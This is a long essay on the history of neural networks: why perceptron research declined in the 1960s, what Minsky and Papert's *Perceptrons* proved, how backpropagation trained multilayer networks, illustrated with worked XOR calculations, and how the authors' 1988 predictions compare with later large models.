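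The lack of a security clearance may also have handicapped Rosenblatt. According to Yovits, he never received one because he had taken part in some kind of peace movement during the Korean War, but Yovits's office managed to work with him anyway. No evidence shows that Rosenblatt lost a particular grant for this reason, but it can hardly have helped him with the other military agencies.

The timing was also bad for reasons unrelated to perceptrons. US government spending on science had grown quickly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but growth slowed from about 1965. Sponsors increasingly wanted practical results, just when the neural network groups were struggling to make progress.

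Access to computers gave symbolic AI another advantage. According to a history of early AI in Communications of the ACM, Newell and Simon could use one of the first modern computers in the country through their jobs at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that supported the Air Force. Clifford Shaw, a programmer, managed to fit their theorem-proving program into the computer's tiny memory.

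Symbolic programs benefited directly as digital computers became faster and cheaper. The best-known neural network machines used analogue hardware for their weights, and the market for analogue computing was shrinking by about 1965. Researchers could simulate networks on digital computers, as Rosenblatt had done from the beginning, but many thought it wasteful to simulate a parallel machine on one that performed a single operation at a time.

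These advantages explain why symbolic AI was better able to recover from setbacks, but they don't show that more money would have saved the perceptron. Denicoff called that conclusion "too easy". In his experience, a new research programme made 80 or 90 per cent of its progress within a few years, and after that researchers always believed that one more year or one more million dollars would bring success.

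### Citations

Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the change without relying on anyone's memory. They searched a large database of scientific publications and found 106,278 connectionist works, using terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning", and 65,522 symbolic ones, using terms such as "expert system" and "Lisp". They compared how many works each collection cited from different periods between 1935 and 2005.

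In their data, connectionist work leads in the early years. Symbolic work gradually overtakes it from the early 1960s and stays ahead until the early 1990s. The change therefore began several years before *Perceptrons* was published.

The method may make connectionist research in the 1960s look smaller than it was. Many of the search terms came into use long after the 1960s, so the citing publications are mostly later ones, and a paper from 1964 counts only if later authors cited it. When researchers abandon a field, they also stop citing its ordinary papers.

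Cardon and colleagues nevertheless call the book's consequences "definitive". The change they describe is gradual, so their data do not support such a strong conclusion. They also repeat part of the official history, writing that Minsky and Papert demonstrated that neural networks could not compute XOR and therefore had no future. The proof covers only a single layer without suitable features.

### Was the missing training method enough?

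Olazaran is right that the proofs did not force anyone to give up multilayer networks, but he gives too little weight to the evidence from researchers' own laboratories. He writes that Minsky and Papert's criticism was no more rational than the other side's defence. By 1969, however, Widrow's group, the SRI group and Rosenblatt had all spent years looking for a general way to train more than one layer, without finding a satisfactory one. Their failure was a good reason to expect that a method would be hard to find, though it did not prove that none existed.

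Widrow's decision is especially hard to attribute to the power of symbolic AI. He did not join that field, and Minsky and Papert's theorems did not persuade him. He could not work out how to correct a hidden unit, so he turned to a related problem that he could solve. More allies or more support from ARPA might have kept him trying for longer, but neither would have given him the method he lacked.

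Olazaran also suggests that Minsky and Papert partly "constructed" the training problem by drawing so much attention to it. He draws on the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, who compared a lagging part of a technology to a section of an advancing army that has fallen behind. The book made the training problem more famous, but Hawkins, Rosenblatt and Nilsson had all described it in print by 1965, and it would have been just as hard if Minsky and Papert had never mentioned it.

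Olazaran argues that Rosenblatt did not answer the book effectively because he "was not powerful enough". This explanation is circular if the only evidence that Rosenblatt lacked power is that he lost. Funding figures provide some independent evidence, but they do not separate the effect of having little money from that of having few results to show a sponsor.

Olazaran's own history of the revival is perhaps the best argument against a purely social explanation. New learning methods for multilayer networks are central to it, and he calls backpropagation the final catalyst for reopening the dispute. If he is right, the earlier lack of a way to train such networks must have helped to close the dispute.

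The technical obstacle does not fully explain the decline either, because symbolic AI survived serious failures of its own, which Cardon and colleagues describe. The National Research Council cut funding for machine translation in 1966, the robot Shakey lost its military support in the early 1970s, and a critical report by James Lighthill contributed to cuts in Britain in 1973. Yet ARPA continued to support symbolic AI, which remained the standard approach and recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Sponsors stopped funding individual projects, but most AI researchers did not conclude that the whole approach was wrong.

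Part of the difference is that symbolic AI had more working programs to show. But Paul Werbos's experience suggests that it had also become hard to propose work on neural networks. In the 1970s he developed a method similar to backpropagation, and according to Olazaran he met considerable resistance to the idea of applying it to neural networks. His method was a possible way to train multilayer networks, so the resistance could not have come from the lack of one.

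The lack of a training method therefore better explains why researchers left in the 1960s, and the dominance of symbolic AI better explains why so few came back in the 1970s. The book probably mattered more in the 1970s. People who had tried to train multilayer networks already knew it was difficult, but someone who had never tried could cite a famous book by two MIT professors as a reason not to fund or supervise such work.

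### How the revival changed the story

The official history was that Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could not work. This no longer made sense once neural networks became successful again and thousands of people were working on them. Many connectionists told a new version, in which symbolic AI had unjustly suppressed a promising field. According to a report of a 1988 conference, even Minsky regretted the book's "chilling effect" on neural networks.

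In both the old and new versions of the story, the book ended neural network research. People had changed their minds only about whether this was good. This may be why popular accounts so often leave out the early departures of Widrow and the SRI group, which fit neither version well.

Olazaran regards the rewriting as further evidence of interpretative flexibility, since the theorems had stayed the same while their accepted meaning had changed. This is true, but in 1969 nobody had a good general method of training multilayer networks, and by the late 1980s many people were using one. That discovery would probably have changed the book's reputation even if institutions had no influence on how people read it.

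### Research that continued

Minsky's claim that ten years passed without a significant paper is not true of neural networks in general, though it may be fair for the theory of single-layer perceptrons. Olazaran mentions Kohonen, Grossberg, James Anderson, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw among those who did important work in the 1970s. Much of this work was connected with psychology or the study of the brain, and Europe was relatively well represented. These researchers worked largely as individuals, far from the main centres of AI.

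One of their subjects was associative memory, in which a network stores pairs of patterns and produces the second when given the first. In the simplest form, each input and output is +1 or −1. To store a pair, the network multiplies each input by the correct output and adds the result to that input's weight.

Suppose a unit with four inputs has to answer +1 to the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and −1 to the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying each pattern by its answer gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), which add up to weights of 0, 2, −2 and 0. With these weights, the first pattern gives a sum of 4 and the second a sum of −4, so both answers have the correct sign. If the second input of the first pattern is missing and counts as 0, the sum falls to 2, and the unit still answers correctly.

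This memory needs no repeated corrections and has no hidden units, so it avoids the training problem that Widrow had failed to solve. It cannot store every set of pairs, because similar patterns interfere with one another, and its output is still a single weighted sum. Von der Malsburg and others avoided the training problem by studying unsupervised networks, which organise themselves according to regularities in their inputs and have no correct outputs to learn.

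Researchers outside the United States and Western Europe also built networks with several layers. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima published the cognitron in 1975, a multilayer network that learned to recognise patterns without being given the correct answers. In the Soviet Union, Alexey Ivakhnenko, who worked in Kyiv, had described a network with eight layers by 1971. He built it one layer at a time. Each new unit combined the outputs of two earlier ones, and he fitted its coefficients to predict the network's final answer. He then kept the units that did best on data he had set aside.

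Ivakhnenko's method uses the correct final answer as the training target for every unit. This was a practical way to train many layers, and he published it within two years of *Perceptrons*. It was not a general solution, because units that each try to predict the whole answer cannot learn a division of labour, in which a unit is useful only in combination with others.

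## What overcame the limits?

The smallest network for XOR divides the work between its units in a way that Ivakhnenko's method could not produce. Its hidden unit detects when both inputs are on. That unit's output is the wrong answer to XOR for three of the four input combinations, but the output unit cannot get all four right without it. Backpropagation can train such a unit because it adjusts each weight according to its effect on the network's final error.

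### A network for XOR

In their 1986 book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams begin with a network like the earlier perceptron for XOR, but with a hidden threshold unit in place of the fixed feature. Each input has a weight of 1 to the hidden unit, whose threshold is 1.5. The other values are the same as before, with a weight of 1 from each input to the output unit, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit to the output unit, and an output threshold of 0.5.

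| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit's output | Sum at output unit | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Without the hidden unit, the output unit would compute OR, which differs from XOR only when both inputs are on. The hidden unit comes on in exactly that case and cancels the signals from the two inputs.

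A designer would have to supply this feature to a single-layer perceptron, whereas a multilayer network has to learn it, starting from weights that do nothing useful.

### How backpropagation finds the weights

Gradient descent fails with hidden threshold units because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the unit's output. Backpropagation therefore uses units whose output changes smoothly. Rumelhart and his co-authors mostly used the logistic function, *y* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), where *s* is the weighted sum minus the threshold. The output is close to 0 when *s* is very negative, 0.5 when *s* is 0, and close to 1 when *s* is large. If *s* rises from −0.7 to −0.69, the output rises from 0.332 to 0.334, which is enough to tell whether the change helps.

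The chain rule of calculus gives the size of the effect. If one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, the rate at which the first affects the third is the product of the two rates. Changing a weight into a hidden unit changes that unit's sum, then its output, the sum at the output unit, the network's output and finally the error. Multiplying the rates along this path gives the weight's effect on the error.

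Let the error be ½(*t* − *y*)², where *t* is the correct output and *y* the actual one. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards:

1. The slope of the logistic function is *y*(1 − *y*), so the output unit's error signal is *d* = (*t* − *y*)*y*(1 − *y*).
2. If a hidden unit has output *h* and a weight *v* to the output unit, its error signal is *dvh*(1 − *h*). If it feeds several units, the products *dv* for all of them are added before multiplying by *h*(1 − *h*).
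3. Each weight changes by η times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the value it carries. As before, η sets the step size.

The last step has the same form as Widrow and Hoff's rule. A hidden unit still has no correct output of its own, but it now has an error signal, which measures how much a small increase in its sum would reduce the final error.

Suppose the XOR network has logistic units and the weights given above, except that the weight from the hidden unit to the output is −1 instead of −2. With both inputs on, the hidden unit's sum minus its threshold is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so its output is 0.622. The output unit's sum minus its threshold is then 1 + 1 − 0.622 − 0.5 = 0.878, so its output is 0.706, when the correct output is 0.

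The output unit's error signal is (0 − 0.706) × 0.706 × 0.294 = −0.147. The hidden unit's is −0.147 × −1 × 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.034. With η = 0.5, one update makes these changes:

| Adjustable value | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight from an input to the hidden unit | 1 | +0.017 | 1.017 |
| Hidden unit's threshold | 1.5 | −0.017 | 1.483 |
| Each weight from an input to the output unit | 1 | −0.073 | 0.927 |
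| Weight from the hidden unit to the output unit | −1 | −0.046 | −1.046 |
| Output unit's threshold | 0.5 | +0.073 | 0.573 |

The network's output for the same inputs falls from 0.706 to 0.649. The weights into the hidden unit increase because that unit reduces the output, which was too high. If the hidden unit's weight to the output, *v*, had been positive, the weights into it would have decreased. Widrow's group had no general way to decide whether to increase or decrease these weights when the output unit's weights could also change. Backpropagation determines the direction automatically because the hidden unit's error signal includes *v*.

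One update corrects only part of the error on one pattern and may increase the error on others, so training repeats the calculation for all the patterns, often hundreds or thousands of times.

One could also estimate these effects by slightly changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network after each change. A network with 10,000 weights would then need 10,000 extra runs for each pattern. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that the backward calculation takes about as much work as running the network forwards once, however many weights there are.

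They also ran into the problem behind Rosenblatt's 1962 counterexample, in which hidden units that start with equal weights never come to differ. They fixed this by starting with small random weights.

Backpropagation was still not guaranteed to find good weights. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Widrow and Hoff's rule avoids this problem because the error surface of a single linear layer is shaped like a bowl, with nowhere to get stuck above the bottom. With hidden units, the surface is no longer guaranteed to have this shape, so researchers had to find out by experiment whether backpropagation would work in practice.

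### The experiments of 1986

Three of the tasks in the chapter bear directly on *Perceptrons*. The figures below are for single successful runs:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Presentations of each pattern | Presentations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 558 | 2,232 |
| Parity | 4 | 4 | 2,825 | 45,200 |
| Symmetry | 6 | 2 | 1,208 | 77,312 |

In the XOR run, the hidden unit learned to turn on when neither input was on, rather than when both were. This works equally well with suitable weights on the direct connections. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and reported only two failures, both with two hidden units and no direct connections. Both failed networks reached the same local minimum, where they gave an output of 0.5 for two of the four patterns.

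Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that the machine learned XOR at all, or that it took 2,232 repetitions. Extra hidden units made learning faster. Yves Chauvin, a student in the same laboratory, found that the average number of presentations fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

For parity, the network learned almost the same arrangement that a Gamba perceptron can use. In the Gamba perceptron, successive units come on as the number of active points rises, whereas the network's hidden units counted the inputs that were off. The connections from the hidden units to the output alternated between positive and negative. Rumelhart and his co-authors wrote that they had not thought of this solution before the network produced it. They tried parity with up to eight inputs, far fewer than the 400 points of the Mark I's retina.

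The symmetry task was to decide whether a row of six points reads the same in both directions. The first of the network's two hidden units gave mirror-image points weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical row produced a total of zero. The three pairs of weights had sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical row could also produce zero. For example, with weights of 1, 2, 4, −4, −2 and −1, a row with only the first, second and fourth points on gives a total of −1. The second hidden unit had the same weights with the signs reversed, so an asymmetrical row always turned on one of the two units.

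*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short paper in *Nature*, reported another run on the same task that took 1,425 passes through all 64 rows. Two hidden units are enough for a row of any length, but in this solution the largest weight doubles relative to the smallest with each additional pair of points, so a row of 20 points would need a largest weight 512 times the smallest. Weights in a multilayer network can therefore still grow exponentially with the size of the task, depending on the solution the network learns.

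In all three tasks, the networks saw every possible pattern during training, so the results do not show whether they could have handled a new one. The chapter acknowledges that small networks sometimes found solutions that did not generalise properly.

A better test in the *Nature* paper used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relatives who fitted. The input had a separate unit for each person and contained no information about nationality, generation or branch of the family.

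After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the network correctly completed the other four, though this was a very small test. One hidden unit had learned to distinguish English people from Italians, another the generations, and a third the branches of the family. Minsky had complained in 1961 that perceptrons had no way to get better features than those provided by chance, but this network had learned useful features from examples.

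Rosenblatt had found that a perceptron trained on figures in one part of its retina did not recognise them in another. A further experiment addressed this weakness by training a network to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any position and in four orientations. Minsky and Papert had shown that this task has order 3, because the distances between pairs of squares are the same in both letters. Rumelhart and colleagues gave each hidden unit a three-by-three patch of the image and forced all these units to have the same weights, so whatever the network learned in one place applied everywhere. The network learned the task after between 5,000 and 10,000 presentations of the eight basic patterns, but its designers had built in the ability to ignore position.

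Local minima were more common in one task, adding two-bit numbers. With two hidden units, the fewest that could do the task, the network got stuck about half the time, but with a third it always succeeded. The *Nature* paper suggests that this is because each additional connection adds another direction in which the weights can move, which may provide a way around a barrier.

### Which premises changed

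None of these experiments refuted a theorem in *Perceptrons*. In each case, either the network did not meet the theorem's conditions or the theorem did not rule out the task.

| Result from 1969 | What the 1986 network did differently |
|---|---|
| One threshold unit connected only to the inputs cannot compute XOR | The output unit also received a signal from a hidden unit that depended on both inputs |
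| A single-layer perceptron cannot compute parity unless a feature depends on every point | Each hidden unit received every input |
| With masks as features, parity needs a weight of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ | The hidden units counted inputs and were not masks |
| Symmetry about a fixed axis has order 2 | The network learned its own features, each depending on all six points |
| Telling a T from a C has order 3 | Each hidden unit received nine points, more than the theorem requires |

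The parity theorem covers every feature that depends on a limited number of points, whether an engineer designed it or a network learned it. Training the hidden units was therefore not enough by itself to escape the theorem. If each hidden unit in the parity experiment had received only three of the four inputs, backpropagation could not have produced the right output for all 16 patterns. Smooth outputs would not have helped, because any function of three points is a weighted sum of masks on those points, even if it takes values other than 0 and 1.

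The theorem did not apply to the network because its hidden units received all the inputs. Backpropagation made it possible to find their weights. Researchers had known since at least 1961 that suitable weights existed, and the 1986 work did not change what they knew about which functions such networks can represent.

Backpropagation changed the case for Minsky and Papert's conjecture that extending perceptrons to multiple layers would be "sterile". Rumelhart and colleagues quoted the "sterile" passage in full and wrote that they had answered the challenge. Their answer was strong if "sterile" meant that multilayer networks would be useless, but not if it meant that they would yield no powerful learning theorem, since backpropagation was not guaranteed to find a solution even when one existed. Their chapter also did not test connectedness, the book's other main example. Minsky and Papert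 did not accept that the experiments had settled the matter, and published their reply in 1988.

### Earlier discoveries

The essential mathematics was older than these experiments. In 1967, two years before *Perceptrons*, the Japanese researcher Shun-ichi Amari published a gradient method that could train networks with hidden units. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described an efficient way to carry derivatives backwards through a long calculation in his 1970 master's thesis, though he used it to analyse rounding errors rather than to train networks. Werbos developed his version in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis. Rumelhart and his co-authors also credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun, who had independently found similar methods by 1985. Someone could therefore have assembled the method by the early 1970s, but the parts were scattered across fields and countries, and the best-known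 American groups had mostly stopped looking for it.

### The algorithm or the hardware?

Faster computers might explain why several people succeeded in the 1980s when Widrow's group had failed in the 1960s. Papert rejected this explanation in 1988, writing that researchers could have run the influential demonstrations in 1970.

He was clearly right about the small demonstrations. The IBM 704 that simulated Rosenblatt's first perceptron could do about 12,000 additions per second. If each presentation took 400 operations, a generous allowance for such small networks, the XOR run would have taken just over a minute and the symmetry run about 45 minutes.

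Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk on a harder problem, converting letters into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. It took seven letters at a time as input and produced the phoneme for the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 adjustable weights, counting thresholds. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it got 95 per cent of the phonemes right. On 439 further words from the same child, it got 78 per cent right.

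Yuxi Liu estimates that training NETtalk took about 10¹¹ operations. The published details suggest roughly a third of that. Fifty passes through 1,024 words, at about five letters per word, make roughly 256,000 letters. For each letter, backpropagation needs about six operations per weight: two to run the network forwards, two to pass the error back and two to work out the weight change. NETtalk had 18,629 weights, so the total is 256,000 × 18,629 × 6, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations.

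The running time supports the lower number. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that their VAX 11/780 processed about two letters per second when training a network of 10,000 weights. That is about 120,000 operations per second, so 3 × 10¹⁰ operations would take about three days. They wrote that training took "a few days". Liu's figure would mean almost ten days. It is still a reasonable estimate to the nearest power of ten, and other NETtalk experiments used more words.

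Either total would have been manageable on some computers of the 1960s. The speeds for the three older machines below are approximate, and the one for the CDC 6600 is well under its peak:

| Computer | Year introduced | Operations per second | Time for 3 × 10¹⁰ | Time for 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1954 | 12,000 | 29 days | 96 days |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 100,000 | 3.5 days | 12 days |
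| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 500,000 | 17 hours | 2.3 days |
| VAX 11/780 | 1977 | 120,000 | 2.9 days | 10 days |

The VAX was no faster than the best machines of the 1960s, but it was much cheaper. A careful programmer could also have saved most of the work by skipping the multiplications for inputs that were zero. Only seven of NETtalk's 203 input units were on at any time, and skipping the rest would have left about a seventh of the network's connections to process for each letter.

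Memory would have been a tighter constraint. NETtalk's training method stored about 37,000 numbers, two for each weight, but the IBM 704 and 7090 held at most 32,768 words in main memory. Packing two numbers into each word would have made them fit, and the CDC 6600 had more than enough memory without packing.

So Papert's claim holds even for NETtalk, one of the largest early demonstrations, if the researcher had access to a leading computer. But Sejnowski and Rosenberg needed more than a single run. They had to choose a network, compare settings and repeat their training, and they limited the window to seven letters partly because of their computing resources. In the 1960s, a computer that could do this work in a few days usually served a whole institution, and few people would have let one unproven experiment occupy it for that long.

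The special machines that neural network groups built were less suitable for backpropagation than general-purpose computers. SRI's projector broke down after 75 passes through 75 slides, or 5,625 presentations, but the parity run needed 45,200 presentations with only four inputs. The machines also used threshold units, which backpropagation cannot train.

Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks, one of her main examples, need huge numbers of multiplications that a computer can do in parallel, but the general-purpose processors of the time worked mostly in sequence. Graphics processors, developed for video games, suited neural networks much better, and in the early 2010s they helped neural networks overtake other methods of recognising images.

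Hooker's argument explains why neural networks took so long to dominate after 1986 better than it explains why nobody at Stanford or SRI found a general training method in the 1960s. Widrow's group failed to train even networks small enough for the computers of the time, because it had no way to assign an error to a hidden unit. More computing power would have let the group try more combinations of changes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. With backpropagation, the same computers could have trained those networks, though not the much larger ones that later made the method hard to ignore.

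## Were the authors' 1988 predictions right?

Minsky and Papert answered the backpropagation experiments in 1988, in an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*. According to *reading perceptron book*, the new edition reproduces the corrected 1972 printing and adds a prologue and an epilogue, because the pair thought that researchers had missed the book's lesson and were repeating history. They argued that the book's lessons, especially that a method can do well on small problems and fail on large ones, carried over to multilayer networks, though they did not claim that their proofs did.

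Minsky and Papert had already given this warning in 1969. In the original introduction, they wrote that perceptrons "usually work quite well on very simple problems" but got worse very quickly as the tasks became harder, and that more units and more running time seldom helped much. They saw no point in experiments that ignored limits that appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

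In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert applied the warning to backpropagation, which they called "merely a particular way to compute a gradient". Backpropagation was still hill-climbing, their term for any method that improves a solution by small steps, and they expected it to have hill-climbing's old weaknesses.

### Papert's objection to wholesale verdicts

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert criticized both camps for seeking a single mechanism of intelligence. On the symbolic side, Allen Newell believed that all knowledge could be written as rules in a "production system", a kind of rule-based program. On the connectionist side, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 collection that included Rumelhart's chapter on backpropagation, expected networks to provide the universal mechanism.

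Papert called this a category error. Even if many systems share a mechanism, it may explain little about any one of them. An experiment on a few simulated neurons does not explain how a person can walk and think at the same time, just as a theory of how life began does not explain why tigers have stripes.

He wanted a theory of tasks instead. It would predict which tasks the XOR network would learn faster than XOR and which more slowly, and explain why that run took 2,232 presentations. As an example of what the theory should cover, he gave the "cost of holism", the extra difficulty of storing several things in the same weights. To learn XOR, a network has to output 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for the other inputs. Either half is easy on its own. A threshold unit with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5 outputs 1 only for (1, 0), and swapping the weights gives the other half.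 But no single threshold unit can compute XOR. For single-layer perceptrons, the And/Or theorem shows that the extra difficulty of combining two easy tasks has no upper bound.

Papert accepted that many signals can sometimes share a medium without harm, as radio waves do. But he thought researchers should assume that sharing might harm a new kind of network until someone had shown otherwise. In his view, most connectionists assumed that it would not, even when their own experiments showed signs of a problem.

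This was a reasonable demand in 1988, when nobody could say in advance which tasks backpropagation would learn. But Papert did not keep to it himself. In the same essay he wrote that networks, like programs that search by brute force, "scale very badly", which is the kind of verdict on a whole class of mechanisms that he had objected to. The And/Or theorem gives no reason to think that recognising handwriting or predicting text takes a multilayer network a lot of computation.

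### Small experiments and large networks

Minsky and Papert pointed out that one small experiment cannot show how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If the problem doubles in size, the time may double, or it may be squared. They made this point about the 1986 parity run, which took 45,200 presentations with only four inputs. They wrote that nobody could tell whether this result was good or bad without knowing why it had taken so many.

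The evidence available at the time was mixed. Rumelhart replied that training time had grown only about linearly as the problems got larger. Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, measured training time for parity with two to eight inputs and found that each additional input made training take about four times as long. At that rate, going from eight inputs to 20 would multiply the time by about 17 million. Both findings can be correct if training time depends on the kind of problem as well as its size.

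DARPA also had to decide how much to trust small experiments. In 1988 a study directed by Widrow led to a proposal for a neural network programme costing $390 million over eight years. DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months. Its deputy director of research, Craig Fields, admitted the programme was a gamble. He said its supporters expected large networks to perform well on large problems, but that the theory was "not good enough to support that statement". Minsky and Papert were therefore right that the optimists had no theoretical basis for their confidence.

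The optimists turned out to be right anyway. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, Yann Le Cun and colleagues (1989) trained a network with 9,760 adjustable weights to read digits from American envelopes. It misread about 5 per cent of new digits. Later networks were many millions of times larger. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted its language model GPT-4's final error at guessing the next piece of text by extrapolating from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The company also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computation.

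So researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as long as they measure several sizes and find a steady trend. This does not work for every task. The same report describes a task on which earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In a 1989 interview, Minsky said that nobody knew whether networks trained by backpropagation could solve "any difficult problems". By July 2025 it was clear that they could. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that its system had solved five of the competition's six problems. The competition's graders gave it 35 points out of 42. The problems were new and too hard for most strong mathematics students, and the system had to write full proofs.

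Faster computers made such systems possible, but the prediction that neural networks scale badly was still wrong as a general claim. Minsky said in the same interview that "efficient" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, whereas a million trials were no longer so bad. But if training time quadruples with each additional input, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about five more inputs. If training time for language or vision had grown as it did for parity, no plausible improvement in hardware would have been enough. The prediction was right about parity trained in this way, and probably about other tasks on which a network can't make useful partial progress.

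### The size of the weights

The epilogue's second objection concerned the weights in the symmetry network with two hidden units. The largest weight doubles with each added pair of points, so for a row of 100 points it would have to be 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) times the smallest. Minsky and Papert had warned in 1969 that for some tasks with more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the full range of weights.

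The arithmetic is correct for that solution, but the exponential growth comes from using so few hidden units. A larger network can avoid it by having two hidden units for each pair of mirror-image points. One turns on when only the left point is on, and the other turns on when only the right point is on. Each needs only weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. The output unit should turn on only when all the hidden units are off, which it can do with weights of −1 and a threshold of −0.5. For 100 points, this network needs 100 hidden units instead of two, but no weight is larger than 1 in size.

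Later designers mostly made the same trade, using many more weights and storing each one less precisely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a language model with 671 billion weights. Most of the multiplications during training used eight-bit numbers, which can take at most 256 values, although the system kept a more precise master copy of the weights. In tests on smaller models, this changed the training error by less than 0.25 per cent. A method that depended on some weights being trillions of times larger than others would not have worked with such coarse rounding.

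### Getting stuck

Minsky and Papert also expected gradient descent to get stuck in local minima of the error. They considered backpropagation less powerful than Rosenblatt's rule for single-layer perceptrons in the narrow sense that it isn't guaranteed to converge. They added that hill-climbing had always been available for easy problems but had almost always become impractical for larger ones.

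Their predictions had some theoretical support. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the right weights can be very hard even for a network of two hidden threshold units and one output unit. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can find these weights for every possible training set in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs. But the theorem is about the worst case, and real training sets are rarely the worst case.

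The 1986 experiment with two-bit addition had already suggested that extra units help, perhaps because they add directions in which the weights can move. At a point where the error is flat, the network is stuck only if the error curves up in every direction. If each direction were independent and equally likely to curve up or down, the chance of being stuck would be one in four with two directions and about one in a million with 20. The directions in a real network are not independent, but the illustration shows why more weights might make it easier to escape such points.

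Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues ran a severe test in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They replaced the correct labels on 50,000 training images with random ones, so there was no pattern to learn. Gradient descent still found weights that gave every training image its assigned label, but the network could only guess on new images. The experiment shows that gradient descent can fit a large enough network to its training data without getting stuck, but not that the network will learn anything useful.

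Minsky and Papert assumed that hill-climbing would become harder as problems grew. They did not take into account that researchers could make the network grow faster than the problem. They were right that backpropagation has no general guarantee of success, but local optima did not prevent researchers from training very large networks.

### Noise from sampling

The XOR, parity and symmetry networks had trained on every possible pattern. A task with 100 inputs has more than 10³⁰ patterns, so a network can train on only a sample. Minsky and Papert feared that random variation in the sample would hide the gradient the network was supposed to follow.

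Suppose that raising some weight slightly would reduce the network's error at an average rate of 0.01 over all patterns, but that the rate for single patterns varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The average over a sample of *B* patterns is then typically off by about 1/√*B*. For 100 patterns, this is 0.1, ten times the true average, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 46 per cent of the time. For a million patterns, it is 0.001, a tenth of the true average. The network can learn without seeing a million patterns before each change, by taking many small steps whose sampling errors mostly cancel out.

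The number of patterns required grows with the inverse square of the signal. If the signal were 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, the network would need about 10¹² patterns just to make the noise as small as the signal. Minsky and Papert had good reason to expect such a small signal for parity, because parity is uncorrelated with any function of fewer than all the inputs, so a partly trained network gets almost no indication of how to change its weights.

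The noise that Minsky and Papert worried about is real, but with images and text even a small sample usually contains enough signal. Le Cun and his colleagues reported in 1989 that their digit-reading network learned much faster when it changed its weights after each image than when it calculated the exact gradient over the whole training set. Many of the images were similar, so a full pass mostly repeated the same information. Training on small samples has been the normal method for large networks ever since.

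### One network or many

Minsky and Papert's last prediction was that one large uniform network would not be enough. They argued in 1988 that the brain's abilities came from many small, specialised networks with specific connections between them. In 1969 they had already written that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They answered the objection that people seem to be universal learning machines by saying that people have highly structured brains, grow up in a structured culture, and still take years to become good learners.

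Minsky applied the same reasoning to symbolic AI. He argued in *Logical vs. Analogical* that there is "no one best way to represent knowledge", and that a rule that looks general in a toy problem has more and more exceptions as the problem becomes broader. Papert likewise expected none of the competing approaches to win, and thought researchers would give up looking for universal mechanisms.

The best image networks of the 1980s supported Minsky and Papert's predictions. The designers of the digit-reading network and of the earlier network that distinguished T from C made units in different places share weights.

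Since 2017, however, many researchers have used a much less specialised design, the transformer. It is a stack of nearly identical layers in which each part of the input can draw information from other parts. People have used it, with small changes, for text, images, sound and proteins. A transformer has structure, but its designers do not tailor that structure to the task in the way Minsky and Papert recommended.

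Some large transformers do contain many small networks. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 "experts", and a learned rule sends each piece of text to eight of them. One further expert processes everything. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active at a time. This resembles Minsky and Papert's picture, but the experts all start with the same form, and the division of labour comes from training. Minsky and Papert were right that specialisation is useful, but they underestimated how much of it a general method could learn.

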